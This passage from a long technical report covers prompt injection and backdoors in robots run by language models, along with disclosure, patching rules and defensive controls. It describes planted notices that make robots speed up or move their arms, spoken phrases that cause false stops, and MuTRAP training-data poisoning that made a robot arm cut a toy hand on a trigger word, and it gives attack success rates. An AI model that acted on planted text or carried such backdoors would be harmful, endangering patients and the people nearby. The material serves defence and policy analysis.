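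Makers are not speeding up to match. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues contacted all three makers. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was not taking reports of flaws or security research from outsiders. When IOActive reported flaws to six robot makers in 2017, four answered, and two of those four promised fixes they never delivered.

The researchers decided not to request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws. They argue that the CVE system does little to get products repaired and mainly gives researchers credit. They also cite a backlog in 2024, when the US National Vulnerability Database left 93.4% of new entries unanalysed for months. These objections have some merit, but a hospital that searches for a robot by name before buying it will not find flaws that have no record, and a database built from public records will undercount them.

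### What robot makers now promise

More robot makers published disclosure policies in 2026, partly because governments required them. KEENON Robotics' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP)* (2026), which exists to comply with Australian rules on smart devices, commits the company to acknowledging reports within 48 hours. The lawnmower maker Yarbo's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) includes legal protection for researchers. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the humanoid maker UBTECH will reply within five working days but has no permanent reward programme.

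The humanoid maker AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) is unusually relevant because it covers the AI models in the company's robots. AgiBot aims to assess a report within ten business days and to provide a fix or mitigation within 90 days where feasible. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* sets a similar 90-day deadline, after which Alias publishes the details even if the maker has done nothing. AgiBot instead wants both sides to agree on the publication date.

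AgiBot's policy does not mention prompt injection. A sign that makes an AgiBot robot swing its arm seems to be in scope, because it exploits an AI model. But AgiBot excludes services it does not operate, so it could reject a report of this attack if the robot's planner ran on another company's servers. It also excludes reports with "no demonstrable security impact", and might argue that a robot that obeyed a sign was working normally.

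Two rules in *Responsible Disclosure* by ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, create two more difficulties: a report must include a manual, reproducible demonstration, and it can't come only from an AI tool. One demonstration is enough to show that a password is missing, but an injection may work only some of the time. If a note succeeds in 27% of trials, as the notes in the basket experiment did with GPT-4o, an engineer who tries it once has a 73% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten independent trials would reduce that chance to about 4%. A useful report therefore has to include the number of trials, the model version, the robot's standing instructions, and the image or sound that reached the model.

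ANYbotics also withdraws its legal protection from any test that risks physical harm, and forbids tests on customers' robots. These rules are sensible, but they limit what a researcher can prove about injuries. Posting a test notice in a working hospital would break both rules. The researcher could instead use a simulator, a robot with its motors disabled, or a mannequin in an empty room. The maker should accept the result without demanding proof that a person would have been hurt.

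### Is an injection a vulnerability?

Many engineers would say that a language model is supposed to follow instructions. OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which opened in April 2023, excluded model safety problems because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. CVE numbers suit these problems poorly for the same reason. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the record for one of the UniBLEed flaws, lists a product (the G1 EDU), a range of firmware versions (up to 1.5.2) and a type of weakness (missing authentication). It is unclear what version range a record could list for a planner that obeys some signs some of the time.

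Fixes are also hard to test. If a researcher had reported only the open order from Dorzhiev's experiments, a maker could have switched to Llama-3-8B, which never followed that order, and closed the report. The robot would still have obeyed the other two versions every time.

Prompt injections already have CVE numbers. In June 2025 Microsoft issued one for a flaw that let instructions planted in an email make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft could describe the product, the boundary the attack crossed and the fix, which it made on its own servers. MITRE's catalogue of weakness types has also included unsafe handling of model prompts since late 2024.

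CVE numbering authorities, which include software companies, government agencies and groups of researchers, issue the numbers, so a maker can't prevent one simply by refusing to reply. Austin Hackers Anonymous, one of these groups, maintains the UniPwn record at NVD. For robots, the most relevant authority may be VicOne, whose researchers carried out the flyer demonstration in Taiwan. VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers AI systems that control physical behaviour, including their "perception, decision-making, and actuation logic". A sign that corrupts a robot's decision fits that description well, although the policy doesn't mention prompt injection.

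The most workable approach is to assign a vulnerability identifier to what the robot allows text to do, rather than to the text itself or the model's general tendency to follow it. For example, "Text seen by the camera can turn off obstacle avoidance in firmware 2.1" describes a flaw in one product. The maker can fix it by removing the planner's access to that function, and anyone can check the fix without knowing what wording an attacker would use. A broader entry such as "This planner can be misled by signs" describes a type of weakness, and nobody can say when it is fixed.

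Under this approach, some cases also don't need a number. If a hospital knows that any sign can reroute its robot, and has accepted this so that wet-floor signs work, a prankster who reroutes the robot with a sign has exploited a documented limitation. The same sign would reveal a vulnerability if it made the robot enter a restricted ward.

Google made a similar distinction in its October 2025 rules for rewarding reports about its AI products. It left jailbreaks and offensive output to its ordinary feedback channels, but offered rewards for reports of "rogue actions", in which an attack changes something in a victim's account in a way that clearly affects security. One of its examples was an indirect injection that makes a Google Home device unlock a door. Google judges these reports by what the attack does and to whom, which is also a good test for robots.

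### Who should receive the report

The BT6 attack on the Unitree Go2 involved at least two companies. Google DeepMind supplied the planner, and Unitree supplied the body with its built-in attack skill. Google DeepMind could train the planner to better resist planted instructions, which might help every robot that uses it. Unitree could remove the skill, which would work regardless of what the planner had read. If another developer connected the two, that developer could also restrict which functions the planner can call.

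Medical devices offer a precedent, because five of the 18 FDA communications concern software components that many makers share. For URGENT/11, a set of flaws in networking software, FDA recommended that device makers work with their operating system suppliers to produce patches. Some devices still used a version that its original vendor no longer supported, which left their makers without a supplier to fix it. Open models create a similar problem, because once a robot maker has downloaded one, its developer can release a better version but can't change the copy in the robot.

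In most cases, a researcher should report to the robot maker first, because the maker decides what the planner may control and can contact the hospitals that use the robot. If the same text misleads the model outside the robot, which is easy to test, the researcher should tell the model supplier at the same time. A coordinator such as CISA or INCIBE can bring in other makers that use the same model. But each additional recipient could leak the report, and a leaked injection may be a single sentence that anyone can print.

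### When publication helps

Publishing an ordinary flaw usually helps once a patch exists, because owners learn that they need to install it. Publishing the exact wording of an injection that works on several robots or models is harder to justify, because attackers can use it as written and there may be no patch.

Suppose attackers make a certain number of attempts on each unprotected robot before publication. Publication multiplies that number by k, because more people know the attack, and leads the owners of a fraction d of the robots to protect them. Attempts on unprotected robots then change by a factor of

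k(1 − d)

so publication reduces them only if k is less than 1/(1 − d). If half the owners can protect their robots, publication helps as long as attempts on each remaining robot less than double. If 90% can, attempts could rise almost tenfold. If nobody can, any increase makes things worse in the short run.

The way a fix reaches robots therefore matters. Unitree fixed its cloud service before Laflamme published, which protected every robot that depended on the service, so d was close to 1 for that attack. A supplier that hosts a planner in the cloud could sometimes protect its robots from an injection in the same way. If the model is stored on each robot, protection depends on the owners, and d may stay low for months.

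The formula leaves out long-term effects, which provide the best argument for publishing without a fix. The researchers who found UniPwn waited four months before going public, and Unitree announced progress nine days after they did. Unitree might have finished the work anyway, but a maker that faces no publicity has little reason to hurry. Buyers also need to know which robots are easy to mislead before they put them among patients. Secrecy may not last, either. A second researcher found the same flaws in Hospira's pumps, and AI agents will make such rediscoveries more common.

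Researchers who find a prompt injection can publish what defenders need without revealing the wording that attackers would use. If a hospital learns that posted notices make a certain robot speed up near people in 30 of 100 trials, and that capping its speed prevents this, it can act without knowing what the notices say. The researcher can publish the type of attack, the conditions, the success rate and any workaround, and give the wording privately to the robot maker and the model supplier, who need it for testing. Samarakoon and colleagues' finding that notes attributed to an authority worked on all three of their models is useful to defenders even without the wording, though it gives attackers a hint that most of them could have guessed.

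## Patch obligations when a flaw cannot be fully fixed

Suppose a researcher tells the maker of the 60 kg delivery robot that a certain posted notice makes the robot speed up near people in 30 of 100 trials. The maker has to decide what to change, how soon, and how to show the change works. US law sets out such duties for medical devices, but they are easiest to meet when an update can remove the flaw completely.

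### Two speeds of updating

Section 524B (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code) took effect in March 2023. It requires processes that keep the device secure and a plan to address, "in a reasonable time", flaws and attacks found after sale. The plan must include coordinated disclosure. The section also requires a software bill of materials that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

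The maker must provide updates and patches for the device and related systems on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" to address "known unacceptable vulnerabilities". It must address critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible out of cycle".

The statute doesn't set a number of days for either. FDA expects the maker to justify its regular cycle in the plan, based mainly on risk. Its guidance contrasts a connected thermometer, which only measures and reports a patient's temperature, with a connected surgery robot, which could do much more harm if exploited and would normally need a shorter cycle. But FDA adds that an attacker might use a seemingly low-risk device to reach others on the same network, so the thermometer's maker has to consider those devices too.

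FDA's "known unacceptable" category includes even flaws that pose only a controlled risk, and updates that simply keep the software supportable. The February 2026 revision of the guidance left this scheme in place. It mainly aligned the text with the new quality management rule, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

Section 524B would not bind the maker of the delivery robot, but its two timelines for patches are easy to apply. The fix for an injection that sends the robot down a longer corridor could probably wait for a scheduled update, but the fix for one that makes it speed up near people would have to come sooner.

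### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The legal phrase "uncontrolled risks" comes from FDA's December 2016 guidance on devices already on the market. A risk is controlled if the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if inadequate safeguards leave that remaining risk unacceptable. The maker rates how exploitable the flaw is and how severe the harm could be, using a severity scale that might run, for example, from temporary discomfort to death. Even in unclear cases, FDA wants the maker to decide whether the risk is controlled.

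Whether FDA classifies a risk as controlled depends on the rest of the device as well as on the flaw. Two of its examples involve the same flaw, an open communication port that the device doesn't use. In one, a design feature stops anyone from loading unauthorised firmware remotely, so an attacker would need physical access and the risk is controlled. In the other, the device has no such protection, and the risk is uncontrolled.

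The risk from a printed notice also depends on the robot's other safeguards. If a separate controller limits the robot to a slow walking pace near people, a planner that requests a higher speed poses little danger. Without that controller, anyone who can print a notice could cause a collision with a 60 kg machine, which could break a frail patient's hip, so the maker should treat the risk as uncontrolled.

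FDA wants makers to reduce uncontrolled risks as quickly as possible. Its guidance also mentions 30 days and 60 days, which people sometimes take for general deadlines. They are in fact part of an offer. A maker must normally report its response to an uncontrolled risk under FDA's rules on corrections and removals, but FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if the maker meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the flaw.
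- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim safeguards and draws up a plan to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, validates the change and distributes the fix.
- It actively participates in an organisation through which companies share information about threats to medical devices.

A maker that takes 90 days loses this exemption and must report, but no rule requires it to finish within 60 days. If it does nothing, FDA may consider the product in violation of the Act.

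Nobody knows how to make a robot's planner immune to planted text, but a maker could still meet the 60-day condition. FDA accepts that a compensating control, a safeguard that reduces the risk without removing the flaw, can sometimes be a long-term solution.

### Why rewording defeats a patch

Engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, like the command injection in Unitree's Wi-Fi settings, by making the software treat the field only as data.

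David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. He points out that a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so marking and training can only approximate a separation between instructions and data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

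An attacker can also evade a list of blocked phrases by rewording the instruction, which can be done in endless ways. In the robot's case, the attacker could also change the language or layout of the notice, or turn the order into a false statement of fact.

David C therefore recommends treating injection as a residual risk that organisations have to manage. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A hospital could reach that conclusion about a robot that lifts patients but accept a slow one that carries trays.

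### Attackers who adapt

Tests with fixed lists of attacks have repeatedly made defences look better than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines two defences that add text to the model's input. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Attacks found by a search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

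The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful attack of each kind against several defences. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some defences that scored best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

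Large models from the leading developers do better, but attacks that rarely work can still succeed if repeated often enough, as when a robot passes the same sign many times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5% per attempt, 320 independent attempts would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, which could lower that chance, but attackers can also learn from their failures, which could raise it.

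Developers now use AI to find such failures before attackers do. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenAI model trained to attack other models, including with instructions inside images. They used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a separate exercise with scenarios left out of training, the attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted a whole set of attacks people wrote for an earlier competition.

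Its results were weaker on attacks and task types the researchers had excluded from training. Average resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although scoring errors sometimes made a perfect score impossible. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

The most recent results are from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026), which tested seven models on 100 simulated tasks. A group of AI agents had up to 320 attempts per task to make the model call an unrelated software function. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model resisted every attempt.

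| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

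Newer Gemini models resisted prompt injection much better than older ones, so replacing a robot's planner can be a worthwhile security update. But Gemini 4 Argon appeared to resist every attack until the researchers used a stronger attacker. A robot's planner could likewise pass a security test and fail it months later because attacks had improved, even though nobody had changed the robot.

These experiments involved software agents, and the researchers turned off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. The functions they tried to trigger were mostly harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse. Using harmless functions makes the results more relevant to robots, because an order to move forward looks harmless too.

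### Three fixes for one notice

If the maker of the delivery robot follows FDA's conditions, it has 30 days to offer hospitals interim protection. It could tell them to turn off sign reading, but the robot would then drive past genuine wet-floor signs. FDA warns that interim protection should not introduce more risk than the original flaw. Lowering the robot's top speed through a service setting would be safer, though deliveries would take longer.

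For the lasting fix, the maker has at least three options.

| Fix | What changes | Main advantage | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | The robot discards text that resembles the notice | Ready within days | Other wordings, and genuine signs discarded by mistake |
| Retrained planner | The model follows planted instructions less often | May help against many wordings and tasks | A lower rate of the same failure, and possible new errors elsewhere |
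| Removed skill | The planner can no longer raise the speed near people | Works whatever the notice says | Other harms that text can cause, and slower deliveries |

A filter that stops the reported notice might not stop the next one. A filter on the planner's output is more promising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine defence set-ups that had to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's answers before they reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, a dangerous plan is harder for a program to recognise than a secret it has been given. The robot's software could reliably reject a speed above 0.5 metres per second, but not every plan that might hurt someone.

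Retraining would probably lower the success rate of attacks. *GPT-Red* is evidence that retraining can work well with a very large and varied supply of attacks, but it may not with fewer examples. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that a model trained on known attacks may still fail on unseen ones, even in the same scenario.

Suppose a hospital has 20 robots that each pass the notice 40 times a day. If retraining cuts the notice's success rate from 30% to 2%, the expected number of dangerous accelerations falls from 240 a day to 16, which is still an uncontrolled risk.

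Removing the planner's ability to raise the robot's speed is the best fix for this flaw. The planner may still treat the notice as genuine, but it can't raise the speed in response. The maker should remove this ability without waiting for a new model. It should also consider retraining, because the same weakness could cause other kinds of harm.

FDA considers a "patch" under section 524B to be an action that modifies device code to address a cyber risk. Removing a skill clearly qualifies. Retraining changes a model's weights, and adding a line to the planner's standing instructions changes only text. FDA would probably accept either as part of an update, but its definition of a patch doesn't clearly cover them.

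### Showing that a fix works

An engineer can confirm that the skill was removed by repeating the threat model's test of the speed cap. For a retrained planner, the evidence is statistical. If the original notice fails in all 100 new trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3%. To get the bound below 1%, the maker needs about 300 trials without a success.

These bounds apply to that notice in those conditions. They do not cover a notice that somebody writes after studying the new planner, so the maker also needs an adaptive test. Its report should include the attacking model, the number of attempts allowed, the tasks, and the share of tasks in which the planner resisted every attempt. A hospital can compare a result such as "Resisted 87% of tasks within 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon" with others, which it cannot do with a claim such as "Blocks prompt injection."

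FDA also expects the maker to check that a fix doesn't create new risks. For the delivery robot, testers should put genuine wet-floor signs, room numbers and handwritten warnings in its path. If they tested only with malicious notices, a planner that ignored every notice would get a perfect score.

The maker has to repeat these tests even if it changes nothing. FDA recommends security testing at regular intervals after release, such as once a year. A year is probably too long to wait between tests of a planner's resistance to injection. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks on 73% of tasks when the attacker was another copy of itself, but only 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model from the same company. The maker should retest whenever a much stronger model becomes available to the public.

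### When the planner belongs to a supplier

Many robot makers will rent a planner that runs on another company's servers. Section 524B places its duties on whoever applies to market the device, and FDA does not let the applicant pass them to a supplier. The device maker has to assess third-party software for security risks, make sure suppliers meet its requirements, and plan how to update or replace a component if support ends. The software bill of materials should come with each component's level of support and the date support ends.

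A hosted planner fits this system badly. FDA suggests keeping a backup copy of source code, but the robot's maker can't do this with a hosted model. The supplier may also retrain the model under the same name, which changes the robot's behaviour without changing the bill of materials. The new version might be better at resisting prompt injection from notices but worse at recognising a patient on the floor.

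The simplest protection is a contract that keeps the planner at one version. The supplier would agree to give notice before changing it, to run the old and new versions side by side for some months, and to report any injection it learns of. The maker could then test the new planner before any robot used it. A robot could also check the version identifier at start-up and remain stopped if it had changed, though this works only if the supplier changes the identifier whenever the planner changes.

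Keeping the same model version can also leave a robot less secure. A maker that had kept Gemini 3.6 Flash as its planner would have a model that resisted only 3% of tasks within 150 attempts, when the same supplier offered one that resisted 87%. FDA advises device makers to plan for security patches that are independent of feature updates, so that an urgent fix doesn't have to wait for new functions. Model suppliers usually deliver both in a single new model, so a robot maker has to retest everything the planner does to get the security improvement.

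If the supplier refuses to fix a prompt injection flaw, the robot maker still has to act. It can restrict what the planner controls, which doesn't require the supplier's permission, or change suppliers.

### Changes that FDA authorises in advance

Routine security patches to a medical device typically don't require a new application to the FDA, but a significant design change can. A new planner in a surgical robot might well count as significant.

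FDA's guidance also sorts the changes that do need an application by their likely effect on cybersecurity. For changes that may affect it, such as new encryption or a new internet connection, the maker has to supply full security documents. FDA lists a changed algorithm among the changes unlikely to affect it, provided the software's structure and connections stay the same. A retrained planner could fit that description, even though retraining might greatly change how easily a sign can mislead the robot. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *FDA finalizes cyber device “select updates” guidance* that FDA will look at known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer who knows about prompt injection could still ask for evidence.

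A predetermined change control plan can reduce the need for repeated applications. Congress created this option in section 515C of the Act, in the same 2022 package as section 524B. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and FDA reviews them with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

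In guidance first finalized in December 2024, FDA asks that such plans for AI software describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The modifications must be specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use.

For a surgical robot with a language-model planner, the plan might allow the maker to install retrained versions of the same model. The protocol could require each version to perform at least as well as the old one on surgical tasks, to obey genuine warnings, and to resist a stated share of adaptive attacks. It should let testers write new attacks for each version, because a fixed list would soon become too easy. It should specify who can restore the old version and how quickly.

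Such a plan would not cover a supplier that changes the model without telling anyone, since the maker would have no chance to run the tests before release. It also would not easily cover a switch to another company's model, which may fail in ways the original assessment did not address. The maker of a delivery robot does not need FDA authorisation, but it could agree on a similar plan with the hospitals that buy its robots. The hospitals would then know which changes to expect and what evidence would come with them.

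### Three measures of patching

FDA recommends that device makers track at least three measures, or equivalent ones, and include them in later applications and in annual reports for the highest-risk devices:

- the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that the maker has updated or patched;
- the time from identifying a vulnerability to updating or patching it;
- the time from the release of an update to its installation on all devices in use, as far as the maker knows.

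FDA asks makers to assess a flaw separately for every version of a medical device still in use. This advice is useful for robots with little change, especially if the model is stored on each robot, because robots in storage or offline may never get an update.

The other two measures can make the worse fix look better. Suppose that over a year one robot maker receives 40 notices that make its robot speed up, and adds each one to a list of blocked phrases within two days. It can report that it patched 100% of its vulnerabilities in an average of two days or less. A competitor records one flaw, which is that text can raise its robot's speed near people, and takes 45 days to remove the skill that allows this. The competitor's robot is safer, even though its average patch time is much longer.

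Makers should count the actions that planted text can make the robot take, which is the most workable basis for assigning CVE numbers. They should separately report how often the planner resists planted text overall, using a test in which the attacker adapts to its defenses.

### The European rules for robots

The closest counterpart to section 524B for robots is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, including nearly all robots run by language models. The manufacturer of the tray-carrying robot, which section 524B does not cover, therefore has binding security duties in the EU. The act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

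The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The maker sends these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

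A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The researcher's 100 trials would not trigger the reporting deadline. A notice posted in a hospital to make the robot charge at people probably would, although it is less clear whether a prankster counts as malicious. The robot's maker can report such an attack only if it recognises it. FDA's 30 and 60 days, by contrast, run from the day the maker learns of the flaw, even if nobody has exploited it.

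The main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and fix them without delay. Security updates will generally have to be free and, where technically feasible, separate from feature updates. Makers will also need a software bill of materials and a coordinated disclosure policy.

The Act is less clear about hosted planners. It treats remote data processing as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker designed the software or is responsible for its development. A general-purpose model that the robot maker rents may not meet this definition. The maker must still exercise due diligence over other companies' components and report any flaw it finds in one to whoever maintains it.

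From the same date, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, as judged by the maker's risk assessment. Read strictly, this requirement would bar any robot whose planner reads signs, because researchers have shown that such planners can follow planted text. Regulators are unlikely to intend such a broad ban. A more practical reading would apply the requirement to particular effects, such as planted text turning off obstacle avoidance. A maker could eliminate those effects before sale, and a test laboratory could check the result.

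## Controls that limit harm after an injection succeeds

Many hospital infusion pumps have a drug library in which pharmacists set dose limits for each drug. A nurse can override a "soft" limit after a warning, but the pump will not deliver a dose above a "hard" limit. If the rate is set to 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5, the pump can block the infusion whether the cause is a typing error or an intruder on the network.

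The hard limit is a compensating control because it blocks the overdose without fixing the flaw that let the intruder in. FDA's 2016 guidance uses the term more narrowly, for protection that users add from outside the device, such as a firewall around an unpatched pump. Either kind can work against attacks nobody has seen before.

A limit only helps if the attacker can't change it. Hospira's LifeCare pumps accepted new drug libraries, which set the dose limits, over the network without checking who had sent them, so an intruder could have raised the limit before raising the dose. A dose limit also can't stop a pump from delivering the wrong drug at a permitted dose.

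For robots, the equivalent principle is that a component that prompt injection can manipulate should not decide whether a movement is safe. Engineers used this idea long before language models. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a capable but uncertified controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when safety is at risk. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) cites an early example, the Simplex architecture from the 1990s.

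### Warnings in the planner's instructions

The easiest defence to add departs from this principle by leaving the planner in charge and telling it to be careful. In an early test, *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to steer a simulated robot towards a red can. The researchers told the model that its instructions might come from an attacker, and asked it to label each input as an attack or not. They report an overall improvement of about 30.8%, but this figure combines changes in detection, task performance and running costs, so it doesn't show how many attacks still worked.

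One safeguard on the same robot followed the principle better. Ordinary software compared each planned movement with the distance to the nearest obstacle, as measured by lidar, and requested a new command if the robot would hit something.

In Samarakoon and colleagues' basket task, a warning cut the attack success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 5.0% to zero on Qwen3-VL, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. When the command stated the sorting rules explicitly, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time.

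The researchers also tried painting over all text in the photograph before the planner received it, and no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. But painting over text would also hide room numbers and medicine labels from a delivery robot, and it would not stop attacks that use speech or false lidar readings.

### False alarms and real ones

An attacker can also exploit a planner's caution. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a home robot that received a picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of nearby speech. They added short English or Chinese phrases to the transcript. Each phrase either ordered the robot to stop or reported a hazard. In a real building, an attacker could play such phrases through a cheap hidden loudspeaker.

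The study covered four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Its seven prompt-level defences include a baseline that treats speech as trustworthy. The table averages the four models' results for the five most effective phrases. "Any disruption" includes stopping, alerting a person needlessly, and acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task.

| Instruction to the planner | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
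|---|---|---|
| Trust speech (baseline) | 68% | 72% |
| Obey only a registered voice | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Slow down and alert someone, but don't stop | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore all speech | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent signals within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

Results varied widely by model. Waiting for three signals reduced disruption to 5% on GPT-5 Nano but left it at 87% on Qwen3-VL. When told to ignore speech, Qwen3-VL rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it acknowledged the warning and did no work. Qwen3-VL often stalled even without an attack, so Steinberg and Gal attribute only about 32 percentage points of its 98% disruption rate to the false warnings.

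The instruction to ignore speech also made the robots miss real dangers. Each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard alerts, and GPT-5 Nano responded to 0.6%. None of the instructions let the models resist false alerts and still respond to real ones. This is partly because a false alert can use the same words as a real one, so a rule based only on the words can't tell them apart.

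A robot therefore needs other evidence to check what it is told. False reports of an overheating motor stopped the robots in 10.9% of trials, compared with 2.4% for false reports of a spill, perhaps because the picture showed a dry floor. A temperature sensor in the motor could show whether it was overheating. The instruction to obey only a registered voice failed for a similar reason, because the planner had only a transcript, which can't be used to recognise a voice. Software that processes the audio would have to check who is speaking.

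Different warnings stopped the robot more often than one warning repeated. On Qwen3-VL, one phrase stopped it in 70% of trials, the same phrase twice in 46%, and two different phrases in 90%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence, even though a single loudspeaker can play them all. Safety training does not seem to be the main reason the robot stops. A version of Qwen3-VL with most of that training removed stopped about as often as the original (14.5% against 13.8%).

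Signs may be easier to judge than speech, because the camera also captures their surroundings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* describes a framework that separates the model that interprets the scene from the one that decides what to do, and assesses how reliable each sign is before the robot acts on it. The framework preserved more than 95% of helpful cues, such as a notice that a microwave was out of order, and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. Many of the misleading signs asked for something harmful, which helped the framework identify them, so a standard wet-floor sign on a dry floor would be a harder test.

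### The Binghamton experiments

A checker can also examine a robot's plan without looking at the robot's inputs. Researchers at Binghamton University developed such a checker after showing how an attacker could corrupt a planner during training.

Robots often share one large model on a server, and each robot adds a small set of trained numbers, called a soft prompt, that adapts the model to that robot's work. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that poisons the data used to train the soft prompt and leaves the shared model unchanged. A program first searches for trigger words that reliably produce the attacker's plan. The attacker then adds these words, paired with harmful plans, to some of the training examples (a tenth in most of the experiments).

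With two trigger words each, seven models of up to 8 billion parameters produced the harmful plan in 97–100% of triggered requests. Without a trigger, the planners behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time, so a buyer who tested such a robot on ordinary tasks would probably notice nothing. In a version with 20 triggers, the least effective trigger worked in 98.1% of tests, and other words set off the attack in only 1.6%.

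The researchers then asked a real robot arm on a wheeled base to serve an apple, and included a trigger word in the request. The robot put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. This single demonstration shows that a physical arm could carry out the plan, but the success rates come from written plans.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Binghamton checker, which is also called PROTEA. The checker starts with a description of the room and removes from it every object that the plan does not involve. A language model then checks the plan's actions one at a time, given the state of the room and the earlier actions. If an action seems malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, another request to the model updates the description, for example to record that a cup now contains detergent, before the model checks the next action.

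To test PROTEA, the researchers wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into 750 ordinary household plans. Some were obvious, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. Others had five or more innocent steps between the harmful ones. As a simpler alternative, they also gave each model the complete plan and room description at once.

In the table, recall is the share of harmful plans that the checker caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

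| Judge | Whole plan: recall | Whole plan: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

PROTEA made these three models worse judges because they raised alarms at actions that looked suspicious only in isolation, such as walking towards a bin. It helped three others that had missed many harmful plans. Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral and Phi-4 caught 79%, 53% and 51% of harmful plans when they read the whole plan, and PROTEA raised their recall substantially, even on the hardest plans.

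False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital, where nearly every plan is harmless. If a checker wrongly rejected one plan in 50, a fleet of 20 robots that each made 40 trips a day would have about 16 false alarms a day, and the staff might well turn the checker off.

### From backdoors to prompt injection

A checker that reviews a robot's plans for danger could limit the harm from prompt injection, because a plan to cut someone's hand is dangerous whatever caused it. Many defences against backdoors would be useless here. Scanning a model for hidden triggers, or replacing it with a clean copy, doesn't help when a sign can mislead the clean copy too.

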